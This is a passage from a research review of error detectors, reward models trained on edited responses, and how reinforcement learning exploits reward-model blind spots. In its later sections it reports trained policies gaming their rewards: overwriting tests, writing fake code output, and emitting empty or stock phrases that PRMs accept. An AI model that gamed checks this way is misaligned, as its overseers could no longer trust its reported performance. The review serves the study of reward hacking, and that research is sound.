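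Models' difficulty correcting errors in their own work can't explain the gap between injected and natural errors in Wu and colleagues' experiment, because both kinds appeared in the model's own solution. A separate detector would also avoid this difficulty, since it reads the solution as someone else's work. But when Tsui presented models' own natural errors as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest or failed to use it.

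### Judging the same errors with another model

Several studies come close to the first proposed experiment, though none trains the detectors on injected errors. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) prompted models from several families to judge answers to nine sets of problems. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from models in their own family, but slightly fewer from models in other families. Even across families, models accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own.

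This fits the shared-belief explanation, but the comparison doesn't control for difficulty. A strong model's mistakes tend to be on difficult problems, and it sees only those mistakes when it judges itself, whereas other families' answers include easier errors by weaker models. In a fair comparison, two models would each judge their own errors and the other's. Both should do worse on the same set of errors if difficulty matters, while each should do worse on its own errors if shared beliefs matter.

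The differences in *Hard2Verify* seem to reflect how hard the errors are to catch more than beliefs shared by the solver and the verifier. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching errors in its own solutions, as we would expect if shared beliefs were the cause. But GPT-5 was also worst on Gemini's solutions, not its own. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were all better at catching errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver of the three.

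*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is the closest match to the proposed experiment because it gives the same natural errors to probes on different models. It studies questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in all 15 random samples and in its default answer. These errors are good candidates for false beliefs, since sampling again doesn't change the result. As models got larger, the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, while the number of inconsistent errors fell.

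The researchers trained probes on several models to distinguish Qwen2.5-7B's consistent errors on science questions from its correct answers. The table gives each probe's AUC.

| Model the probe reads | Family | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, which wrote the answers | Same | 0.825 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Same | 0.813 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Different | 0.813 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Same | 0.869 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Different | 0.874 |

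Model size mattered much more than model family. If shared beliefs were the main obstacle, the Llama probes should have clearly beaten the Qwen probes of similar size, but the two small ones tied and the large ones differed by only half a point. Adding a small probe to the original one helped slightly more when it came from a different family, with the AUC rising to 0.845 for Llama and 0.836 for Qwen.

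This is evidence against a strong form of the shared-belief explanation, but it doesn't rule out the explanation for detectors trained on injected errors. Every probe had learned from labeled natural errors, which could have taught even the original model's probe to detect errors that match the model's false beliefs. The comparison also lacks a model from another family that is about the same size as the one that wrote the answers.

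A different model won't necessarily make different errors, either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models agree more often. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. The two findings are compatible because the 9.6% is a share of all Qwen's consistent errors, including those on questions Llama answered correctly.

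### Natural errors from the wrong source

The same problem can arise when the training errors are natural but don't come from the current policy. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) collected wrong answers from Gemini 1.5 Flash, paired them with correct ones and trained the model to turn each wrong answer into the correct one. As training continued, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts by the original model, but its rate of correcting its own new first attempts fell.

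Gemini 1.0 Pro showed a similar pattern in code. After training on paired answers, it repaired 59.8% of a fixed set of faulty programs written by another model, up from 47.3%. But when it revised its own programs on HumanEval, a different problem set, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%, whereas the untrained model had gained 3 points by revising. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the drop amounts to three programs, but the large improvement on another model's errors clearly didn't carry over.

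Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts worked much better. Kumar and colleagues' method repaired about the same share of the fixed set of programs, 60.6%, but raised accuracy on the model's own HumanEval answers by 12.2 points between the first attempt and the second. Testing only on that set would have shown almost no difference between the two methods.

Using the model's own errors isn't always enough. Kumar and colleagues found that a model can learn to give its best answer first and then change almost nothing, which also earns a high reward in training. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) describes a pilot that trained Qwen3 models on verified corrections, each continuing from a point where a solution had already gone wrong. The models got better at predicting such corrections but didn't reliably get better at recovering from errors when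 generating text themselves. The pilot used only 20 to 25 held-out questions per model.

In some conditions, though, training on inserted errors does teach models to correct themselves. Ye and colleagues pretrained models on solutions with inserted errors, each followed immediately by its correction. They were more accurate than models pretrained on the same amount of error-free text, even when about half of the steps had an inserted error. After pretraining, adjusting a small number of weights on the same kind of data gave no significant improvement, but retraining all the weights worked with enough data.

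The difference from Wu and colleagues' result may therefore depend partly on how much training the model gets and when. Ye and colleagues could also match natural errors more easily, because they had removed arithmetic and common-sense difficulties from their problems, which left one main kind of mistake to imitate. Imitating it crudely, by inserting a random later step too early, was nearly as effective as using carefully designed errors.

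### Synthetic data for high-stakes conversations

Probes trained on synthetic data can work well on real data when the task doesn't depend on the model's mistakes. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognize conversations, such as requests for medical advice, in which the model's response could lead to serious harm. GPT-4o wrote all the training examples. Its first examples relied too much on particular words, so the researchers varied the situations and styles and removed examples that a word-counting classifier could label easily.

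The probes' average AUC was above 0.91 on six outside datasets, five of them natural, including medical records and people's conversations with chatbots. They did about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors, while using roughly a millionth of the compute.

The result is somewhat weaker evidence of transfer than the AUC suggests. GPT-4o labeled both the training and the test data, so the probes may have learned its particular way of applying the label "high-stakes", although people mostly agreed with its labels. The test sets also excluded ambiguous examples. With the threshold set to flag 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model. Some shortcuts also remained. One probe flagged a harmless question about using emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery, but not the same question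 without the word "emergency".

Transfer is also probably easier for this task than for error detection. Whether a conversation is about a medical problem is usually clear from the text, and a model can represent that topic without noticing a mistake of its own. A reward model that checks a policy's calculations has to notice errors it would make itself if it is prone to the same mistakes as the policy.

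Adding just 32 real labeled conversations from the target setting still improved the probes significantly, and with more, they outperformed the best prompted language model. Probes trained on both synthetic and real examples also did better than probes trained on the real examples alone, even with 256 real examples.

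## Preference reward models trained on edited responses

A preference reward model scores a whole response, so the score can depend on length, formatting and tone as well as errors. If the model has learned that longer answers usually win, a policy can raise its reward by writing more instead of making fewer mistakes. To prevent this, several groups have trained reward models on edited responses, much as earlier researchers trained classifiers on edited reviews.

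### Quality edits and style edits

A quality edit makes a response better or worse, for example by replacing a correct date with a wrong one, so the score should change. A style edit alters only wording or format, so the score should stay the same. Let Δ = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) be the difference between the scores of two versions. A loss that uses both kinds of edit is

L = − Σ_quality log σ(Δ) − (λ/2) Σ_style [ log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ) ],

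where y₁ is the better version in each quality pair and λ sets the weight of the style pairs. The first sum is the usual pairwise loss, and the second treats each style pair as a tie. With λ = 1, a style pair adds 0.69 to the loss when the scores are equal and 1.13 when they differ by 2 points in either direction, so training pulls the two scores together. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026) use this loss in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* to train a reward model called Crome, although their printed formula has the wrong sign before the second sum.

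A reward model trained only on quality edits can learn to reward length as well as accuracy. Suppose the reward is w_q × accuracy + w_s × length, and an edit that raises accuracy by 1 also raises length by 2. The edit then raises the reward by Δ = w_q + 2w_s. Training can increase Δ through either weight, and the gradient for w_s is twice as large as the gradient for w_q. For a style pair with the same difference in length but no difference in accuracy, Δ = 2w_s. Training the model to score that pair as a tie pushes w_s toward zero, so the model has to use accuracy to rank the quality pairs.

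### Training on paraphrases

The simplest style edit is a paraphrase. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, first tested how much rewording changes the way existing reward models rank responses. They started from RewardBench, a standard collection of prompts, each with a better and a worse response, and applied 28 transformations that should leave the ranking unchanged. Some paraphrase the text or add typos. Another adds the comment "# bad" after every line of a correct program and "# good" after every line of a wrong one.

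A test of ten of the top reward models on RewardBench found that accuracy fell substantially for models of every type and size, in many cases to below 50%. Of the seven models that output a score, the one with the highest original accuracy lost first place after 18 of the 28 transformations.

One transformation showed that reward models scored well on RewardBench's unedited math pairs partly by recognizing the answer format. In every pair, the right solution gave its answer in a box and the wrong one gave it under an "# Answer" heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%.

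Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues then had Llama 3 70B paraphrase the responses in a training set and trained a reward model with the loss

( r(x, y) − s )² + α ( r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ) )²,

where s is the response's rating, ỹ is its paraphrase and α is 10. The second term penalizes any difference between the two scores. The table compares this model with a standard one trained on the same ratings.

| Part of RewardBench | Standard: original pairs | Standard: transformed pairs | Paraphrase-trained: original pairs | Paraphrase-trained: transformed pairs |
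|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard (subtler differences) | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning (math and code) | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

On Chat Hard, training on paraphrases roughly halved the drop in accuracy on transformed pairs, from 16.6 to 8.7 points. Only 3.6 points of that improvement came from higher accuracy on the transformed pairs, and the rest came from lower accuracy on the original ones. On Safety, the paraphrase-trained model was less accurate on both the original and the transformed pairs.

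The benefit carried over to other kinds of edit. For edits other than paraphrases, the average drop on Chat Hard shrank from 17.1 to 8.9 points. Oddly, the drop on paraphrases barely changed on Chat Hard, from 6.6 to 6.4 points, although it shrank clearly on Chat and Safety.

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues consider accuracy on transformed pairs the better measure of quality, because models may have overfitted to RewardBench. The format swap supports their view. But a policy is unlikely to write text with scrambled letters or ten quotation marks on each side, so the original pairs are closer to what a reward model scores during policy training.

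They also used both reward models to improve a policy. In one test, each reward model chose the best of 64 responses. In another, the policy was fine-tuned on the chosen responses. Llama 3 70B, which had also written the training paraphrases, judged the results and preferred those from the paraphrase-trained model in up to 59% of comparisons. No people rated the results.

### Recombining responses across prompts

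Developers can also create ties without editing any text. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, moved responses between prompts. Each training example contains a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. For each example, their method draws two others at random, which supply four unrelated responses, and forms 14 new pairs:

- In eight pairs, one of the prompt's own responses competes with an unrelated one, and the prompt's own response wins.
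- In the other six, two unrelated responses compete, and the label is a tie.

Suppose 10% of preferred responses and no rejected ones begin with "Sure, here is the response:". In the original pairs, whenever only one response has this opening, that response wins. In the eight new pairs with a winner, the opening is equally common among winners and losers. If we combine these with the original pair, a response that has the opening when the other doesn't wins only 56% of the time. This makes the shortcut much weaker, and the ties weaken it further. Liu, Xiong and colleagues claim that training on the combined data eliminates the effect of such features, but the original pairs still favor the opening.

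They tested this case by adding the opening to a tenth of the preferred responses in the training data. They then added it to candidate answers at random and had reward models choose among them. The model trained on recombined data chose fewer answers with the opening than a standard model did.

The method assumes that the cues a policy will exploit don't depend on the prompt. This is reasonable for length, bold type and stock phrases, but not for cues such as flattery, which depends on what the user wrote. The new pairs also teach the reward model little about errors, because they favor a response written for the prompt even if it was the rejected one, and a policy's wrong answers are usually on topic.

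Some errors, such as 12 × 8 = 98, are wrong whatever the prompt. If one of two unrelated responses contains such an error, the tie label trains the reward model to ignore it. This might help explain a mixed result on RewardBench, where recombination raised average accuracy from 80.6% to 84.2% and Chat Hard from 51.5% to 65.6%, but lowered Reasoning from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu, Xiong and colleagues suggest that stock features matter less in math and code, which would explain a lack of improvement but not a decline. When Srivastava and colleagues trained the same kind of model on different preference data, Reasoning rose slightly, so the decline may depend on the data.

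To measure the effect on a policy, Liu, Xiong and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy to favor one response over another without scoring new responses during training. The policy wrote five responses to each prompt, the reward model picked the best and worst, and the policy trained on those pairs. The policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 was 52.5% with the recombined reward model and 33.5% with the standard one. Its answers were also 29% shorter with the recombined model. The ties contributed little, since the adjusted win rate was 51.7% without them.

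*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), which trains reward models on responses designed to fool them, also found recombination effective. Recombination's effect on answer length is less certain. In Srivastava and colleagues' experiments, a DPO policy trained with a recombined reward model wrote slightly longer answers than one trained with a standard reward model.

### Editing named attributes

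Crome combines both kinds of edit. Srivastava and colleagues built its training data in four steps:

1. For each question, Gemini 2.0 Flash lists a few attributes that a good answer should have, such as accuracy or conciseness.
2. It rewrites the worse answer to improve one attribute, or the better answer to degrade one, while trying to change little else. For a question about the causes of global warming, one rewrite improves accuracy by explaining that the gases trap heat.
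3. The method pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Two answers about a play from 1621, for example, appear under a question about computer cables.
4. The researchers keep the new pairs that a standard reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

Step 3 uses an unrelated question to deal with side effects of the quality edits. For example, an edit that makes an answer clearer may also make it longer. When neither answer addresses the question, clarity shouldn't matter, but the answers still differ in length. Labeling them a tie therefore trains the model to ignore length. As with recombination, it may also train the model to ignore errors that would be wrong whatever the question.

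Srivastava and colleagues also tried using paraphrases as ties, though they warn in their 2025 preprint that a paraphrase may accidentally change the content. In another version, they rewrote the worse answer to match the content of the better one but kept the worse answer's style. That version did best on reWordBench, while the version with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench.

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) describes recombination as weakening the effect of irrelevant features and Crome as strengthening the effect of relevant ones. Crome's developers therefore don't have to guess which cues a policy will exploit, but they depend on a language model to list what makes an answer good. If the list for a physics problem omits correct units, no quality edit teaches the reward model to check them.

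The preprint shows theoretically that the number of edited examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features, which is encouraging. But the result assumes that edits are perfect and that relevant attributes don't influence irrelevant ones. In practice they do, as when making an answer clearer also makes it longer.

On reWordBench, which Srivastava and colleagues had to reconstruct, average accuracy was 60.0% for a standard reward model, 64.7% with recombination and 73.1% for Crome. Crome did better on 21 of 23 transformations, with an average gain of 9.1 points. More than half of the total gain came from three transformations that add jailbreak prompts, which are designed to elicit harmful answers. Without those three, the average gain is about 4 points. Crome did 31 points worse on a transformation that appends the wrong program to the right one and the right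 program to the wrong one. The added code never runs, so a reward model has to identify which program does.

Crome also did better on unedited responses, scoring 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 81.2% for the standard model and 82.5% with recombination.

| Part of RewardBench 2 | Standard | Recombination | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 58.7% | 55.8% | 65.3% |
| Safety | 54.9% | 57.3% | 66.7% |
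| Math | 63.9% | 66.1% | 61.8% |
| Following precise instructions | 33.8% | 37.5% | 31.9% |

Crome did better than the standard model on facts and safety but slightly worse on math and precise instructions. The edits may again have taught the model mainly about what they changed, if rewriting for accuracy or clarity rarely produces the mistakes a solver makes. However, when Gemma 2 9B wrote up to 16 solutions to each grade-school problem, Crome chose correct ones more often than the other two reward models. Those solutions contained natural errors, so this is some evidence of transfer.

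Results on length show why testing reward models on fixed responses isn't enough. On RewardBench pairs where the right response was at least 100 tokens shorter than the wrong one, Crome chose correctly 83.2% of the time and the standard model 63.5%. This suggests that Crome relies much less on length. Yet a DPO policy trained with Crome wrote answers only 4% shorter than one trained with the standard model. The Crome policy had a higher length-adjusted win rate (59.9% vs. 52.4%), but the unadjusted win rates were nearly the same (78.5% vs. 77.7%).

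### Tests built from perturbations

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a test that varies errors and style separately. For chat, GPT-4o inserted factual errors into its own correct answers, and people checked the results. For math and code, the researchers sampled GPT-4o repeatedly and kept one right and one wrong answer to each problem, so these errors are natural. This selection excludes problems that GPT-4o never solved, and therefore its most consistent errors.

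Each response comes in concise, detailed and Markdown-formatted versions. In one example, a reward model gave a score of 4.48 to the correct answer, which says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. A longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66.

The best reward model tested in 2024 picked the correct response 74.7% of the time when both responses had the same style. When the wrong response was more detailed or better formatted, accuracy fell to 46.6% overall, with 28.4% on math and 30.7% on code.

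Averaged over all styles, that model scored 69.5% on chat, where the errors were inserted, but 60.6% on math and 54.5% on code, where they were natural. The lower scores could reflect a transfer gap or a difference between the tasks, since checking a program is different from checking a fact. Measuring the transfer gap would require natural errors in chat answers or inserted errors in math and code.

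In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured confidence instead of accuracy. A reward model's confidence in a pair is σ(Δ), where Δ is the better response's score minus the worse one's. The researchers edited the prompts or responses of RM-Bench in ten ways and calculated an effect size, the average loss of confidence divided by the standard deviation of the losses. To check whether a loss could be due to chance, they randomly flipped the signs of the individual differences many times and counted how often the result was as large.

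This method can detect a weakness before it changes any rankings. On chat, 22 of the 26 reward models lost significant confidence under at least one edit, and 15 did so under edits to both the prompt and the response. (In their text, Zang and colleagues report 21 failing models rather than 22.) Replacing words with synonyms and translating the responses did the most damage.

Zang and colleagues conclude that reward models are robust in math and code but brittle in chat and safety. The math and code results may be weaker evidence of robustness than this suggests, because even the best models in RM-Bench were not far above chance on these subjects. Many reward models may have started with confidence too low to fall much.

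More recent work suggests that such weaknesses persist. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on 1,203 response pairs, each containing a good response and one that exploits a known flaw. The pairs covered 13 patterns, and the study found severe failures on some. Fixed edits may also miss weaknesses specific to one reward model. *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (2025) found failures more effectively by steering text generation toward a reward model's mistakes than by making edits that ignored the model.

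### Where each result comes from

The table sorts the main results by what the researchers measured. Arrows go from the standard reward model's result to the modified model's. Best-of-n selection uses natural responses and leaves the policy unchanged, so it doesn't count as training.

| Method or test | Edited responses | Natural responses | Policy trained against the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
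| Paraphrase training | Chat Hard accuracy: 54.1% → 57.7% | Chat Hard accuracy: 70.6% → 66.4% | Judge preferred it to the standard model; the 59% maximum also covers best-of-64 |
| Recombination | Chose fewer answers with an inserted opening | RewardBench: 80.6% → 84.2% | Length-adjusted win rate: 33.5% → 52.5% |
| Crome | reWordBench: 60.0% → 73.1% | RewardBench: 81.2% → 87.8% | Length-adjusted win rate: 52.4% → 59.9% |
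| RM-Bench | Inserted chat errors: 69.5% for the best model | Math 60.6% and code 54.5%, with some responses restyled | Correlation with policy performance: 0.55 |
| Reward Auditor | 22 of 26 models lost confidence | Empty | Rank correlation with policy performance: −0.88 |

Only the cell for Reward Auditor's result on natural responses is empty, because Zang and colleagues report how much the models' confidence changes when the prompt or the responses are edited, not how well the models judge unedited pairs.

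The two correlations in the last column are weaker evidence than they appear. The one for RM-Bench comes from only four reward models and could be due to chance (p = 0.07), though RewardBench's correlation was lower, at 0.21. For Reward Auditor, Zang and colleagues selected five reward models with low risk scores and five with high ones, which tends to inflate a correlation. They used each reward model to train two policies, one under normal conditions and one with noisy prompts and instructions to write in the altered styles. GPT-5 then compared the two policies. The higher the reward model's risk score, the worse the second policy did relative to the first. But because the researchers told the second policy to use those styles, the experiment doesn't show that a policy would find the weaknesses unprompted.

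The policy results for the three training methods come from language models judging which answer was better, not from counts of errors. The experiments also involved little optimization. In Liu, Xiong and colleagues' experiment, the reward model scored only responses the policy had written before training, so the policy couldn't try new responses and learn which ones the reward model overrated.

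## How optimization exploits the errors a reward model misses

Training on a reward model's scores can make a policy worse. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) use the term reward hacking for cases where optimizing an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. Here the proxy is the detector's score, and the true reward depends on whether the answer is right.

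Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if raising its average can never lower the average true reward. Almost no proxy meets this standard. Suppose a proxy gives a correct answer 1, a subtly wrong one 0.8 and an obviously wrong one 0. A policy whose answers are half correct and half obviously wrong averages 0.5, while one that gives only subtly wrong answers averages 0.8 and is never right. This proxy is hackable even though it ranks the correct answer first. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) summarize the result by saying that, apart from trivial cases, an unhackable proxy has to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward.

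But the definition concerns what could happen. A policy that could write all three kinds of answer and trained long enough on these three scores would end up writing correct ones. Whether training makes a policy better or worse depends on how it changes the mix of answers along the way.

### How selection changes the mix

In the simplest kind of training, the policy writes many answers, the detector accepts some of them, and the policy learns to imitate those. Suppose type i makes up a share p_i of the answers and the detector accepts a fraction a_i of that type. Among the accepted answers, type i then appears in proportion to p_i × a_i. If the policy reproduces this mix and the acceptance rates stay the same, the next round multiplies each share by a_i again. After t rounds,

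share of type i = p_i a_i^t / Σ_j p_j a_j^t.

In this example, 60% of a policy's answers are correct, 20% contain one type of error, and 20% contain another. The table compares two detectors that usually catch the first type, accepting only 10% of those answers, and usually miss the second, accepting 80%. One detector accepts 95% of correct answers and the other accepts 70%.

| Rounds | 95% detector: correct | 95% detector: missed type | 95% detector: acceptance rate | 70% detector: correct | 70% detector: missed type | 70% detector: acceptance rate |
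|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 20% | 75% | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| 1 | 76% | 21% | 90% | 70% | 27% | 71% |
| 5 | 88% | 12% | 93% | 61% | 39% | 74% |
| 10 | 94% | 6% | 94% | 44% | 56% | 76% |

Both detectors miss the same errors and differ only in their false alarms. Each round multiplies the ratio of missed errors to correct answers by 0.80 / 0.95 ≈ 0.84 with the detector that has fewer false alarms and by 0.80 / 0.70 ≈ 1.14 with the other. In this model, a missed error displaces correct answers only if the detector accepts it more often than correct answers, so false alarms matter as much as misses. The peer-review detector described earlier flagged 22.1% of clean reviews. If it served as a reward, any error it accepted more than 77.9% of the time would become more common relative to correct work.

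With the 70% detector, accuracy rises to 70% in the first round and then falls, while the acceptance rate keeps rising, so a developer watching only the reward would see steady progress. With the 95% detector, the type of error it misses also becomes slightly more common at first, because it replaces some of the errors the detector catches. Early growth in missed errors therefore does not always signal a problem.

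Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. The usual measure is the KL divergence, the average log ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one. If the penalty has weight β, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its initial probability times exp(r / β), where r is its score. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the same form for a single penalized training step. If every answer of type i has the score r_i,

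share of type i = p_i exp(r_i / β) / Σ_j p_j exp(r_j / β).

Repeated filtering is the special case in which r_i = log a_i and β = 1/t. If we use the acceptance rates themselves as scores and set β to 0.1, the missed type ends at 7% with the 95% detector and 48% with the 70% detector. A larger β keeps the mix closer to where it started, but it doesn't change whether missed errors become more common relative to correct answers.

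Errors of the same type are rarely all equally likely to be caught, and this matters more the longer training lasts. Suppose the detector catches 90% of the errors of one type but always accepts the other 10%, which all use a certain phrase. The errors with that phrase make up only 2% of all answers at the start, but they are accepted every time, while correct answers are accepted 95% of the time. Their share of all answers grows to 5% after 10 rounds, 30% after 50 and 85% after 100. If each error of this type instead had an independent 10% chance of being accepted, the whole type would die out. A test on a fixed set of errors would show 90% recall in both cases.

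### Random and repeatable misses

Rad and colleagues analyze what happens when a detector's mistakes are random. They use Youden's index, J, which is the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones. For GRPO, a common algorithm that compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt, the share of wrong answers p changes as

dp/dt = −η (J / s) p² (1 − p)²,

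where η is the learning rate and s is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, wrong answers die out, and a smaller J only makes this slower. If J is negative, they take over. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems with artificial noise in the rewards, and accuracy did change direction at J = 0.

In the worked example, J starts at 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50 with one detector and 0.70 − 0.45 = 0.25 with the other, so both should lead to learning. But with the 70% detector, J drops to about −0.02 after one round, because most of the remaining wrong answers are of the missed type. Rad and colleagues' equation allows for such changes because it gives only the direction of learning at each moment. J measured before training therefore can't guarantee a good outcome if the detector misses some types of error much more often than others.

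Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested repeatable mistakes directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained models on sums of decimal numbers, which a program can check perfectly, and built known errors into the checker.

| Error built into the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Flips some verdicts at random | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Slower learning; Qwen switched to Chinese |
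| Accepts answers close to the right number | Stalled below the normal level |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stalled below the normal level |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Fell almost to zero |

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that final accuracy was 85.6% with a clean checker, 64.3% when the checker's errors were tied to the word "Certainly", and 0.6% when they were tied to "python". After writing "Certainly", the policy still worked through the sum, but to use "python" it wrote code-like text and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by a word's average true advantage, which is how much better or worse answers containing the word are than other answers to the same question. Phrases with a negative advantage led to collapse if they were common and tended to disappear if they were rare.

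The share of errors the checker accepted at the start didn't predict the outcome. One experiment compared a checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the right number with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker accepted fewer wrong answers at first but led to worse results, probably because it trained the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

The "python" result also shows a limit of the selection formula. The checker always accepted correct answers, so under the formula, false answers shouldn't have become more common relative to correct ones. But the formula assumes that a policy can repeat correctness the way it repeats a habit such as writing fake code. On a new problem, an honest attempt sometimes fails. If a detector accepts 95% of correct answers, 10% of honest mistakes and 80% of exploits, it will accept an honest attempt more often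 than an exploit only if the attempt succeeds more than 82% of the time.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that reward hacking was less common when the problems were easier. They trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems with a flaw that let the model overwrite the tests. Every unmonitored run ended in reward hacking when the model could initially solve 20% of the problems, compared with 60% of runs when it could solve 49%. *SimHack* (2026) found across 325 training runs on coding problems that a policy's initial rate of hacking isn't enough to predict when hacking takes hold. The training settings and chance also matter, and presenting problems in order from easy to hard made hacking worse. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Wong and colleagues' result, because they made the whole set easier rather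 than changing the order.

Wong and colleagues also compared repeatable mistakes with random ones, which a policy can't learn to trigger. They penalized hacking using either a real monitor or the true labels with some flipped at random. The flipped labels, at 70% or 90% accuracy, did as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training.

However, random errors aren't always harmless. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, while a Qwen model lost less than 4 points with 40% flipped. They also note that under a fixed training budget or a KL penalty, random errors can both slow learning and lower final accuracy.

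### Overoptimization curves

The pattern of true quality rising and then falling is familiar from older work on preference reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a "gold" reward model stand in for human judgment. It labeled the data for training weaker proxy models, and then scored the policies that trained against those proxies. For reinforcement learning, the gain in the gold score followed the curve

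R(d) = d (u − v log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and u and v depend on the proxy and its training data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(u/v − 1). The gain is gone at d = exp(u/v), about 2.7 times as far from the start, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. If u/v is 3, for example, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of about 55 and is back where it began at about 403.

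Larger policies gained less from optimization but overoptimized by about the same amount. A KL penalty raised the proxy score a policy could reach at a given KL distance but did not measurably improve the gold score. This fits the selection formula, in which the penalty limits how far the mix moves but not which types gain share.

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve to methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length didn't reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse, so removing one known shortcut isn't necessarily enough.

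More training data for the proxy allows more optimization, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad and colleagues find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√( min{ log M, K } ),

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it doubles the useful KL divergence and raises the achievable gain by about 41%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

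The initial policy wrote the responses in those comparisons. A million comparisons between correct answers and copies altered by a rule would probably support less optimization, because they contain less information about the answers the policy writes.

### Policies trained against PRMs and learned verifiers

More recent experiments have used PRMs and learned verifiers as rewards, often on problems whose answers a program can check. Researchers can then compare the reward with true accuracy instead of with another model's score.

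| Reward | What happened | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork PRM, 1.5 billion parameters | Reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4% | Tiwari and colleagues |
| Qwen PRM, 7 billion parameters | Reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps, while accuracy fell to zero | Tiwari and colleagues |
| A PRM used to judge whole answers | Accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 71% to 31% | Gupta and Joshi |
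| A fine-tuned verifier that writes out its judgment | Reward and true accuracy diverged near step 450 | Gupta and Joshi |
| A language model as judge | 94% of outputs became the words "Thought Process:" | Gupta and Joshi |
| A judge that answers yes or no | 5 of 10 runs on MATH collapsed, mostly to empty answers | Gupta and Joshi |

The policy trained against the Qwen PRM ended up writing a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. This PRM looks for wrong steps, and the sentence doesn't contain any. A perfect error detector would accept it too, so training on more types of error wouldn't fix this failure. The reward also has to depend on whether the policy has answered the question.

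The Qwen PRM was fairly good at spotting synthetic errors. When Tiwari and colleagues changed the numbers in a problem but left the solution alone, the PRM's score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by 0.85 on average. When they inserted an unfounded assumption into the reasoning, it fell by 0.78. These tests did not predict what the policy would do, because they used full solutions and the policy stopped writing full solutions.

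The policy trained against the Skywork PRM did write solutions. To test how much of its reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had these solutions rephrased without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy averaged 0.246, so about 43% of the gain from training depended on wording. The rest of the gain remained after rephrasing, but that doesn't mean the reasoning had improved, since almost all of the policy's answers were still wrong.

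The labels used to train a PRM can influence which exploit a policy finds. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* describes policies trained against two PRMs built from the same model and the same solutions, one with human step labels and one without. Both policies eventually hacked their reward, but the one trained against the unsupervised PRM did so much later. The policy trained against the supervised PRM learned to submit answers with no reasoning steps. This exploit disappeared when the researchers trained a third PRM by the supervised method but replaced the human labels with the unsupervised PRM's judgments. The exploit therefore seems to have depended on the labels rather than the training method.

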